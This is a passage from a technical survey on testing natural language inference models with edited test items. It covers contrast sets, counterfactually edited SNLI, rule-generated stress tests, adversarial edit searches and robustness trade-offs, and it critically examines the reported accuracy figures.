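Models may do worse on the edited items because those items are harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues had team members who hadn't written the edits answer at least 100 original and 100 edited items for each of four datasets. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, so difficulty explains little of the models' losses there. On Quoref, a set of reading questions about who or what a phrase refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or faulty items may explain part of the model's loss.

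A poor result on a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near some test items. A model can do well and still have a wrong boundary, because the experts wrote only a few of the possible neighbours.

### Alpha-2, the edited test set for tables

InfoTabS has included a hand-edited test set, alpha-2, since its release. Experts edited its hypotheses to turn entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues report that the experts changed an average of about 2.2 words per sentence, and no more than two words in 72% of the hypotheses. They left the neutral hypotheses alone. Since every table has three hypotheses of each kind, the swap keeps the labels balanced.

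| | Alpha-1 | Alpha-2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.04% | 83.88% |
| RoBERTa-large, with the table | 74.88% | 65.55% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained and tested with a random table | 65.11% | 52.55% |
| RoBERTa-large, hypothesis only | 60.48% | 48.26% |
| Same answer every time | 33.33% | 33.33% |

People do equally well on both sets, while RoBERTa's score drops by 9.33 points. With 1,800 pairs in each set, sampling variation would typically produce a difference of only about 1.5 points.

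The average understates the loss on the hypotheses that the experts edited. RoBERTa labels about 1,348 pairs correctly in alpha-1 and 1,180 in alpha-2, a difference of 168. Only 1,200 of the alpha-2 pairs have an edited hypothesis. If the model does equally well on the neutral pairs of both sets, all 168 additional errors are on those 1,200 pairs, and its accuracy on them falls by 14 percentage points.

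The scores for each label support this assumption. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues report them as F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with the share of its answers for that label that are correct. From alpha-1 to alpha-2, F1 fell from 74.69 to 57.06 for entailment and from 69.85 to 62.14 for contradiction, but rose from 77.85 to 80.36 for neutral. If accuracy on the neutral pairs also rose, accuracy on the edited pairs fell by more than 14 points.

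Shankarampeta and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from both training and testing. Their RoBERTa classifier, which received the four most relevant rows of each table, scored 80.25% on alpha-1 and 64.66% on alpha-2. This drop of 15.59 points is close to the estimate. With two labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the edits cut the classifier's lead over that baseline from about 30 points to about 15.

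The comparison with the hypothesis-only model suggests that RoBERTa's score drops on alpha-2 because artifacts no longer help it, rather than because it ignores the table. The hypothesis-only model loses 12.22 points, more than the full model does. Having the table raises the score by 14.4 points on alpha-1 and 17.3 on alpha-2, so RoBERTa benefits from the table at least as much when the hypothesis is edited. The artifacts contributed to its score on alpha-1 but often point to the wrong label on alpha-2.

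Training on other NLI data first reduces the drop in accuracy from alpha-1 to alpha-2. Shankarampeta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a mixture of four sentence-pair datasets, and then on InfoTabS with their fill-in-the-blank method. The model reached 77.33% on alpha-1 and 72.4% on alpha-2, a gap of about five points, compared with nearly nine for an ordinary classifier with the same table format. Other people wrote the additional datasets, so their artifacts may differ from those in InfoTabS, which would make artifacts less useful to learn.

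The hypotheses in alpha-2 come from different tables than those in alpha-1, so the two sets contain no before-and-after pairs. Researchers can compare a model's average scores on the two sets, but they can't measure how it responds to a particular edit or calculate undersensitivity or contrast consistency.

### Edited SNLI

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI and had crowd workers edit them. They kept the originals alongside the edited pairs. In one task, workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the premise unchanged. In the other, they rewrote the premise twice and kept the hypothesis. Workers had instructions to write coherent text and make no unnecessary changes.

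Three other workers then checked the label of each new pair. If they disagreed, the researchers decided. Kaushik and colleagues kept an original only if all four of its edited versions passed, which removed about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with these edits, gives the final size as 2,266 originals and 9,064 edited pairs. Of the edited pairs, 1,600 are for testing.

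Some edits are small. For a premise about an older man with glasses, one worker changed the contradiction "The man has no glasses" to the entailment "The man wears glasses". Another version, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral. Other edits replace most of the content. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field".

A label can be unsound even when several people have checked it. One premise describes farmers in a field, accompanied by a "lady with a baby and four other children". Kaushik and colleagues list "The lady has three children" as a contradiction and its edited version, "The lady has many children", as an entailment. But the children may not be hers, so a strict reader would call both hypotheses neutral.

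BERT models trained on the original pairs lost more than 30 points of accuracy on pairs with an edited premise. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, the original and two edited ones, and each premise requires a different label. A hypothesis-only model must give the same answer all three times, so it gets exactly one in three right, whatever artifacts the hypothesis contains. This score isn't guaranteed when the hypotheses are edited instead, because the person who rewrites a sentence may leave new artifacts in it.

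Kaushik and colleagues looked for artifacts by training a hypothesis-only model on the originals and edits together. Such a model labels about 69% of pairs correctly on the original SNLI data, but it did little better than guessing on the combined data. This suggests that the workers' new artifacts were weak, although the pairs with edited premises would have hidden some of the artifacts' effect.

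### Does training on the edits help?

When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on original and edited pairs together, it improved considerably on both. Training on the edits may help a model learn what matters for the label, or it may prepare the model for a test with the same kind of edits.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the first explanation on MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text instead of photo captions. They trained RoBERTa-base separately on three sets: about 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. The model trained on the edited set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on the ordinary set of equal size. If editing a pair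 takes a worker as long as writing a new one, researchers who want a model that generalizes gain nothing by paying for edits.

Huang and colleagues suggest that variety matters. Edited versions repeat most of the original's words, so the edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize small edits to film reviews. Their program rewrites more of each review, and in some settings these looser versions were better training data than human-edited ones.

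One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label. The model trained on the edited set did worse on this test than both of the others, including the one trained on only 1,700 pairs. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction already present in the originals.

The two studies are consistent. Training on edited pairs helped considerably on other edited SNLI pairs. On other kinds of text, adding edited pairs to the originals also helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues still recommend such edits for test sets, where the repeated wording is an advantage because it isolates the effect of the change.

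### Cost and the editors' own habits

Most edits took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes each, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Their contrast sets contain at most about 1,000 examples, and some are much smaller. The BoolQ set has 70 groups, which gives its group score of 59% a standard error of about six points, so two models can be ranked with confidence only if their scores differ widely.

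People who edit quickly develop habits, as people who write hypotheses do. An editor in a hurry might add "not" or change "The animals are running" to "The animals are sleeping", and "sleeping" is one of the words that already signal contradiction in SNLI. Edits like these make a model's score too high.

The hypothesis-only result for alpha-2 doesn't rule this out. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only model on the ordinary training set, so it could learn the crowd workers' habits but not any new habits the experts introduced. It still scored 48.26%, well above 33.33%, at least partly because the neutral hypotheses kept all their artifacts. A direct check would be to train a hypothesis-only model on sentences edited by the same experts, as Kaushik and colleagues did with their workers' edits.

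Gardner and colleagues reduce the problem by having a dataset's creators make the edits instead of crowd workers, because the creators know which abilities it should test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, since the edits would then reflect that model's weaknesses. But the creators can only test for problems they think of, and Gardner and colleagues don't expect them to find every gap.

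### Edits written by language models

Large language models can write such edits much faster than people. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method in which a language model rewrites a text so that it should get a chosen new label. A separate classifier (BERT in the main experiments) then labels the rewritten text. If the classifier doesn't give the chosen label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

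Wang and colleagues measure success by how often the classifier's answer changes. For film reviews, the best versions of iFlip reached between 98% and 100%. SNLI was harder:

| Language model | Hypothesis edits, one attempt | Hypothesis edits, best iFlip version | Premise edits, best iFlip version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 40.4% | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4% | 75.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 53.4% | 68.0% | 59.2% |

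The figures for one attempt come from FIZLE, which simply asks the model for a minimal edit. Hypotheses are easier to edit than premises, probably because they are shorter.

These success rates do not measure how often the new label is correct. Suppose a language model changes "The album was released in 1979" to "The album was released in 1978", and the classifier still answers entailment. This edit belongs in a test of undersensitivity, but iFlip counts it as a failure and has the model try again. If a harmless rewording makes the classifier change its answer, iFlip counts that as a success, although the gold label is the same. A test set built from the successes would therefore leave out many of the classifier's undersensitive errors and could contain wrong labels. iFlip is better suited to its main purpose, explaining what would change a classifier's answer, than to producing test items.

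Wang and colleagues also used the edits as training data, an indirect test of their quality. Trained without edits, their classifier labelled 40.87% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Adding hypotheses edited by people raised this to 58.40%, whereas the best set of edits by OLMo2-7B raised it to 44.13%, and most of the other sets lowered it. On test hypotheses edited by people, the classifier scored 33.85% when trained without edits, 56.95% with human edits and at most 37.64% with the language model's. Human edits therefore led by at least 14 points on SNLI hypotheses, although Wang and colleagues call their advantage marginal. That description is accurate for film reviews, where one iFlip version slightly outperformed human edits.

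OLMo2-7B is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model would probably write better edits. People can also check the labels afterwards. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each verification, so even with three people checking each label, using a language model to write the revisions would remove a large part of the cost.

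## Test sets generated by rule for sentence pairs

A program can turn the sentences of an existing dataset into thousands of test pairs if a rule supplies the labels. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) made such a set from premises in SNLI's training data. The program copied a premise, replaced one word and used the result as the hypothesis. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Synonyms and more general words produce entailments, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy".

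A premise always entails an exact copy of itself, so every contradiction in the set comes from an edit that flips the label. A model that labels such a pair as entailment has in effect ignored the edit.

### One replaced word

The set has 8,193 pairs in 14 categories. One category contains synonyms. The others contain mostly contradictions and cover antonyms (two lists), cardinal and ordinal numbers, nationalities, countries, colours, drinks, rooms, materials, vegetables, instruments and planets. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a model's mistakes. To avoid nonsense such as "Michael Syria" for "Michael Jordan", the program discarded sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that was rare in Wikipedia.

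Three crowd workers then checked each pair. They said whether the sentences described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. A single complaint about grammar removed the pair, and the majority's answers to the other two questions determined the gold label. People found the result easier than SNLI itself, but the systems of 2018 did not:

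| System | SNLI test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | not applicable | 85.8% |
| Always answers contradiction | 33.0% | 87.4% |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% |

KIM is the exception among the trained systems. It extends ESIM with information from WordNet, a database that lists the synonyms and opposites of words and the broader terms they fall under. This adds less than a point on SNLI but 18 points on the new set. The WordNet lookup, which has no training, derives the label from the relation between the old word and the new one.

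The overall scores are hard to interpret because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. The constant-answer baseline, which labels every pair a contradiction, scores 87.4%, higher than any system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues advise using the set only alongside the ordinary test set. ESIM leaned toward entailment, probably because the two sentences in each pair shared almost all their words. It got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet lookup, but only about 61% of the pairs in the other categories.

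The differences between the contradiction categories are better evidence, since a general preference for one label would affect them all alike. ESIM scored 96.1% on colours, 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. Its accuracy rose with the number of training contradictions that had the same two words, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. It was 40.2% for word pairs with no such examples, 70.6% for pairs with one to four, and 98.5% for pairs with at least a hundred. ESIM had apparently learned each pair of mutually exclusive words separately.

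Pre-trained models largely solved the problem within a year. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) measured scores of 92.2% for the smaller version of BERT and 94.2% for the larger one. MT-DNN, which adds training on nine language tasks to BERT, reached 94.8%. These scores are above the constant-answer baseline and close to the human estimate. None of these models looks words up in WordNet, so they probably learned the word relations from their large pre-training corpora.

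### Stress tests for six weaknesses

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined 100 MultiNLI pairs that a leading system had labelled wrongly and sorted them by apparent cause. They attributed 29% of the errors to misleading word overlap and 13% to negation, then wrote rules to generate large test sets for six of the causes.

Two of the tests consist of new sentence pairs labeled by rule. For the antonym test, the program uses the original sentence as the premise and replaces one word with its opposite to make the hypothesis. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". The label is always contradiction. The numerical test takes its premises from algebra problems. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, the program can write "less than 750 pounds" for an entailment and "more than 350 pounds" for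 a contradiction. It makes neutral pairs by swapping the two sentences of an entailment, since Tim could have less than 750 pounds without having 350.

The other four tests keep the original label. They add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, add "and true is true" five times to the premise, or misspell one word. The added phrases are true in any situation, so they can't change the correct label.

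Three people checked samples of 100 pairs. At least two of them agreed with the rule's label for 91% of the numerical pairs and 86% of the antonym pairs, so a perfect reader would score well below 100% on the antonym test. One kind of antonym error occurs in transcribed speech, where replacing a final "yes" with "no" doesn't contradict the sentence before it.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained model. The table gives accuracy on the genres that also occur in the training data, except for the numerical test, which has only one version.

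| Test | Gold label | Six systems, 2018 | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited MultiNLI | Original | 63.5–74.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Antonyms | Contradiction | 6.3–36.4% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers | New, any of the three | 21.2–31.3% | 56.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| "and true is true" | Original | 47.2–58.3% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| "and false is not true" | Original | 39.5–52.4% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
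| Longer premise | Original | 48.0–63.7% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Misspelling | Original | 51.1–68.3% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

The 2018 systems were undersensitive to edits that changed the correct label and oversensitive to added phrases that left it unchanged. On antonyms, about 86% of their errors were false answers of "entailment", as were 78% of the numerical errors shared by the strongest and weakest systems on that test. With the added phrases, most of the new errors were false answers of "neutral". For one system, adding "and true is true" raised the share of errors that were false neutrals from 35% to 86%. Naik and colleagues designed "and false is not true" to test whether the word "not" leads systems to answer "contradiction", but it too mainly produced false neutrals.

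The model may fail in both ways because it treats shared words as a sign of entailment. Replacing a word with its antonym leaves the overlap high, so the model still predicts entailment. Adding an irrelevant phrase lowers the overlap, so the model predicts neutral instead.

This explanation doesn't fit all the later models. On the "and false is not true" test, BERT and XLNet mostly mislabeled entailments as neutral, while RoBERTa mostly mislabeled neutral pairs as entailments, though all three had about the same accuracy. Aspillaga and colleagues also varied the number of added phrases. Adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by nearly 20 points, but accuracy rose with each repetition and was almost back to normal after five. If lower overlap were the whole problem, more repetitions should have lowered accuracy further.

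### Searching for an edit that works

The test sets of 2018 contain the same items for every model. NatLogAttack, the program by Zheng and Zhu that derives labels from natural logic, instead chooses its edits by trying them on the model under test:

1. It takes a pair that the model labels correctly and chooses a label for the edited version. Logic then determines how the new hypothesis must relate to the old one, for example that the old one must entail it.
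2. A parser finds the words after which the direction of inference reverses, such as "all" or "not". This tells the program whether a more general or a more specific word is needed at each position.
3. The program collects replacements from WordNet and from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It can also insert or delete descriptive words and phrases, or add a negation.
4. DistilBERT scores how natural the candidates sound, and the program keeps at most 100.
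5. The program submits the candidates one at a time until the model gives a wrong label. If none succeeds, it makes further edits to the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. It stops after 500 attempts.

In a label-preserving attack, the premise is "Betty lives in Berlin" and the hypothesis is "Betty lives in Germany". The program changes "Germany" to "Federal Republic of Germany", and the label stays entailment. In a label-flipping attack, the premise describes two men working in front of a train. The program replaces a hypothesis that contradicts the premise with "It is not true that nobody is working", which the premise entails, but RoBERTa still predicts contradiction.

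Zheng and Zhu had at least three crowd workers judge each edit that fooled the model, and counted the attack as successful only if a majority chose the intended label. By this measure, NatLogAttack's label-preserving attacks on BERT and RoBERTa succeeded in 36% to 40% of cases on SNLI and MultiNLI. The best of five earlier attack programs was at most 2.3 points behind. NatLogAttack led by 8 to 14 points on two other datasets, one of which specifically tests the kind of inference that natural logic handles. The earlier programs choose words by similarity and often change the label they are supposed to preserve. One changed "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany" and kept the label as entailment.

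For label-flipping attacks on SNLI, the success rates included these:

| Change of label | Model | Success rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | BERT | 37.9% | 1.0 |
| Contradiction to entailment | BERT | 33.4% | 1.0 |
| Contradiction to entailment | RoBERTa | 36.4% | 1.8 |
| Entailment to neutral | RoBERTa | 56.8% | 2.6 |

Label-preserving attacks on SNLI needed 43 to 45 attempts on average. Zheng and Zhu conclude from the difference that models are more vulnerable to label-flipping edits. The success rates support this only for changes from entailment to neutral. For other label changes, they are about the same as for label-preserving attacks.

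The number of attempts may also be low because some edits meant to change the correct label fail to do so. If a model rightly keeps its answer after such an edit, the program counts the model as fooled and stops searching. Workers can reject the edit, but only after the program has stopped looking for a valid one.

### Why the failure rates are not comparable

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI models, distinguishes stress tests from adversarial evaluation, which generates data to fool a particular model. On a fixed test set, the failure rate is the share of edits that a model gets wrong, whereas when a program searches for edits that fool a model, it is the share of original pairs for which the program finds at least one.

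Suppose a model mislabels a share *p* of all possible edits, and its errors are independent. With one edit per pair, its failure rate is *p*. If a program may try *k* edits per pair, the rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 87% for *p* = 2% and *k* = 100. Real errors tend to cluster on certain pairs, which lowers this figure, but the failure rate still depends on how many edits the program may try.

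Wrong gold labels have the same effect. If 2% of the edits in a fixed set have the wrong label, a perfect model loses two points, but if 2% of a search program's candidates do, it can appear to fail on 87% of the pairs. Human checks therefore matter much more for searched edits.

NatLogAttack attacks only pairs that the model originally got right, while accuracy on a stress test includes pairs that it got wrong from the start. NatLogAttack's label-preserving edits caused a RoBERTa model to misclassify 36.5% of SNLI pairs, and another RoBERTa model got 35.7% of the pairs wrong in the "and true is true" test. These figures are similar by coincidence. Attack success rates can be used to compare two models if they come from the same search, with the same limit and human checks.

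Researchers can also save the edits that a search finds and use them as a fixed test set for other models. Such a set is harder than a random sample of edits, especially for models similar to those the search targeted.

### How many machine-made attacks people rejected

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) builds a test set in this way from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Programs edited the examples to make BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models give wrong answers, using edits meant to preserve the correct label. Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled people too, but that figure includes examples that programs removed before anyone had read them.

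For word edits to MultiNLI pairs, the process went as follows:

| Stage | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|
| The edit did not fool all three models | 41.4% |
| The edit changed more than 15% of the words | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed on a label | 8.6% |
| People agreed on a different label | 5.0% |

Only about 19% of the attacks reached human readers, who rejected 71% of them. On the other four tasks, readers rejected between 53% and 70%. The rejection rate depended strongly on the type of edit. For MultiNLI, readers rejected about 35% of the examples from a program that makes typing errors, but 77% to 83% of those from the other four programs, which mainly replace words.

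Not every rejected example had a wrong label. Some ordinary MultiNLI pairs would also fail to get four matching votes, since individual workers chose the gold label for only about 80% of a sample of them. The clearest cases of wrong labels are the examples where workers agreed on a different label, about 26% of those they saw. The earlier filter probably increased this share, because it keeps exactly the edits that change all three models' answers, and good models will all change their answers when an edit really changes the correct label.

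*Adversarial GLUE* also contains 194 items from the numerical stress test. RoBERTa scored 28.35% on them, while Aspillaga and colleagues measured 64.9% on the full test. A random sample of that size is very unlikely to produce such a gap, so the items were probably ones that similar models had already failed.

### When training against small changes goes too far

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that an obvious remedy for oversensitivity, training a model to give the same answer whenever an input changes only slightly, can cause undersensitivity. Given a measure of distance between inputs, let *ε*\* be the size of the smallest change to an input *x* that changes its correct label. Suppose that some harmless change is larger than *ε*\*, and that a developer trains the model to ignore all changes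 up to a size *ε*.

- If *ε* is no larger than *ε*\*, the training doesn't cover the harmless change, and the model may still be oversensitive to it.
- If *ε* is larger than *ε*\*, the training covers a change that alters the correct label, and the model learns to ignore it.

No choice of *ε* rules out both errors. Avoiding both would require a measure of distance under which inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known neighbour.

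Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One model was proven to label at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.4. The proof assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another. They edited 50 images by hand within this limit, trying to make people see a different digit. The model's labels matched people's on only 12% of these images. On 100 images edited by a program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on 63%.

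Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the program's edits that changed what people saw, an ordinary model agreed with people on 51%, while five models designed to resist small changes agreed on 8% to 27%. This weakness doesn't show up on the ordinary MNIST test set because its images leave gaps between the digit classes, much like the gaps contrast sets are meant to fill.

In text, the size of a change is an even poorer guide to meaning, as one-digit edits and paraphrases show. Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off on MultiNLI. They attacked models with synonyms, which should preserve the label, and with antonyms, which should change it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

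| Training method | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced (best on antonyms) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. It made BERT and RoBERTa much less oversensitive to synonyms but more undersensitive to antonyms. A2T, another training method aimed at synonym attacks, protected less against them but had almost no effect on the antonym results. Chen and colleagues' balanced method trains the model to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It reduced both kinds of error, and ordinary accuracy changed by less than a point, rising slightly for BERT and falling slightly for RoBERTa.

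In some of the antonym attacks counted as successful, the model's answer was probably correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premise that says the weather is great and that "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the premise entails a hypothesis about outdoor activities. Such cases inflate the antonym figures, but they can't easily explain why SAFER raised them.

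The choice of synonyms may explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues chose synonyms whose word vectors had a similarity score of at least 0.8. Glockner and colleagues found contradictory word pairs with scores above 0.9, and Decomposable Attention got 20.2% of those pairs right. SAFER may therefore have taught the models to treat some contradictory words as interchangeable.

The analogy with images is weak here. The MNIST defences cover every change up to a certain size, including any that alter the digit. Training on synonyms covers only the replacements on a list, and a developer can remove any that change the meaning. For text, the trade-off therefore depends on which edits the model is trained to ignore, as the results for A2T and the balanced method suggest.

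The trade-off also doesn't explain most of the failures on the stress tests, since those models were trained in the ordinary way. A better model can improve on both misspellings and antonyms. BERT scored 79.5% on misspellings and 64.6% on antonyms, compared with 65.0% and 13.2% for the BiLSTM baseline, a simple 2018 system. Large language models can also be insensitive to drastic edits. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 kept between 36% and 56% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI after nouns were deleted.

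## Test sets generated by rule for tables

Shankarampeta and colleagues generated fourteen test sets by editing hypotheses from InfoTabS and leaving the tables unchanged. Six sets use one type of edit, and the other eight apply two or three types in sequence.

| Type of edit | Items | Example of an edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,800 | Peter Hendersno produces only rokc albums |
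| Paraphrase | 1,800 | In the second part of 1979, the album was recorded |
| Negation | 1,726 | The genres of the album are not pop and rock |
| Name | 1,646 | John Doe produces only rock albums |
| Location | 1,229 | Breakfast in America is recorded in Syria |
| Number | 837 | The album was released on 1 March 1978 |
| Negation + characters | 1,726 | The gejnres of the alzum are not pbp and rock |
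| Paraphrase + name | 1,721 | Only rock albums are produced by John Doe |
| Negation + name | 1,677 | John Doe's album was not recorded in 1979 |
| Number + characters | 837 | The album was recorded in the last hplf of 459 |
| Number + paraphrase | 837 | In the second part of 1278, the album was recorded |
| Number + negation | 817 | The album was not released on 29 March 346 |
| Number + name | 776 | John Doe's album was recorded in 731 |
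| Number + paraphrase + name | 776 | The album by John Doe was recorded in 3147 |

The edits were made with TextAttack and CheckList, two software libraries for testing language models, and partly by hand. The paraphrases came partly from Pegasus, a text-generation model. The workshop version names QuillBot, an online paraphrasing tool, instead of Pegasus, but lists the same fourteen sizes.

The hypotheses come from the development set and alpha-1, which together have 3,600. A program can change a number only if the hypothesis contains one, so the number sets are small. The sets don't all contain the same hypotheses. For example, the paraphrase + name set has 75 more items than the set with only name edits. A difference between scores on two sets can therefore come from the hypotheses as well as from the edits.

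Some of the edits are large. The printed examples of character edits misspell two to four words of a six-word sentence, whereas the misspelling test by Naik and colleagues changes one word. Some of the new numbers are absurd, such as the years 346 and 3147. A reader can reject "recorded in 3147" without looking at the table, so an item like this is a weak test of whether a model uses the table.

### Pattern-exploiting training

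The sets served to compare the usual RoBERTa classifier with pattern-exploiting training (PET), the method in which the model fills a blank with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Shankarampeta and colleagues used a version called ADAPET, which trains the model on two tasks:

1. The model fills the blank. Its probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, so it has to learn both which of the three words is correct and that no other word belongs there.
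2. The blank already contains a label word, and some other words of the input are hidden. If the label word is correct, the model has to restore the hidden words. If it is wrong, the model has to give them a low probability.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The album was released in 1979" and the year is hidden. The model should restore 1979 when the blank contains "Yes" and avoid 1979 when it contains "No".

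Shankarampeta and colleagues used PET to preserve what RoBERTa had learned in pre-training. They hid a name or number in entailed hypotheses, gave the models the table and asked them to restore what was hidden. RoBERTa's first guess was right 59.4% of the time before any training on InfoTabS, 29% after classifier training and 59.7% after PET. The comparison is biased towards PET, because restoring hidden words is part of its training. A model trained as a classifier may still have the knowledge but no longer be able to use it to restore hidden words.

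They tested eight PET models, which differ in how training hides words, whether the model first trains on other NLI datasets, and whether a classifier is added at the end.

### Scores on the edited hypotheses

The table gives accuracy when the models receive the eight table rows most relevant to the hypothesis. "PET + NLI data" is a PET model first trained on the mixture of four sentence-pair datasets. The last column shows how many of 100 sampled labels a human evaluator accepted.

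| Test set | Classifier | PET | PET + NLI data | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (alpha-1) | 76.56% | 78.1% | 80.2% | |
| Paraphrase | 70.56% | 72.3% | 73.8% | 89 |
| Location | 67.6% | 70.0% | 67.7% | 79 |
| Characters | 63.05% | 62.8% | 65.9% | 99 |
| Number | 56.1% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 81 |
| Number + characters | 54.43% | 58.8% | 57.1% | 77 |
| Negation | 53.7% | 58.1% | 64.8% | 93 |
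| Negation + characters | 39.39% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 88 |
| Number + negation | 36.13% | 42.7% | 53.2% | 80 |
| Name | 32.7% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 97 |
| Paraphrase + name | 30.79% | 22.6% | 28.3% | 94 |
| Number + paraphrase | 27.46% | 59.5% | 58.4% | 77 |
| Negation + name | 19.08% | 16.1% | 20.0% | 96 |
| Number + name | 15.72% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 96 |
| Number + paraphrase + name | 13.04% | 10.1% | 11.7% | 95 |

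Paraphrasing and misspelling are the easiest edits to interpret because neither is supposed to change the label. Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's score by 6 points and misspelling lowered it by 13.5. Most of this loss is therefore oversensitivity, although the evaluator rejected the labels of 11 of the 100 sampled paraphrases.

Misspellings can also disrupt row selection, but this doesn't explain much of the loss. When the classifier received every row, it still scored only 61.5% on misspelled hypotheses.

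PET did better than the classifier on eight sets and worse on six: the five with name edits and the character set, where it trailed by a quarter of a point. The improvement on negation is the most convincing. PET led by 4.4 points with eight rows, 12.9 with four rows and 5.3 with the full table. On number + negation, it led with eight and four rows but trailed by 8 points with the full table.

Training first on the four other datasets raised the negation score by another 6.7 points and the number + negation score by 10.5. Training first on MultiNLI alone left PET's negation score at 56.1% and lowered its number + negation score to 28.3%. The four datasets include one of examples that people wrote to fool models and one based on fact-checking, and either may have supplied useful negated sentences. Separating the benefit of the extra data from that of PET would require an ordinary classifier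 trained on the same mixture.

Adding a classifier on top of the basic PET model raised its score on four of the eight sets with combined edits and lowered it on the other four. Shankarampeta and colleagues nevertheless write that adding a classifier on top of PET helps on the combined edits.

### A doubling that depends on one score

The largest gain in the table is on number + paraphrase, where PET scored 59.5% and the classifier 27.46%. The paper says that all the PET models did about twice as well as the classifier on this set. But the classifier's score looks wrong, because it scored 56.1% on number edits alone, and paraphrasing alone lowered its score by only 6 points. Misspelling is a more disruptive edit than paraphrasing, yet adding it to the number edits lowered the score by less than 2 points.

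The paper's appendix repeats the tests with two other table formats:

| Rows the model receives | Classifier | Range of the eight PET models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight most relevant | 27.46% | 51.5–61.0% |
| Four most relevant | 52.56% | 48.9–59.5% |
| All | 56.98% | 49.3–62.3% |

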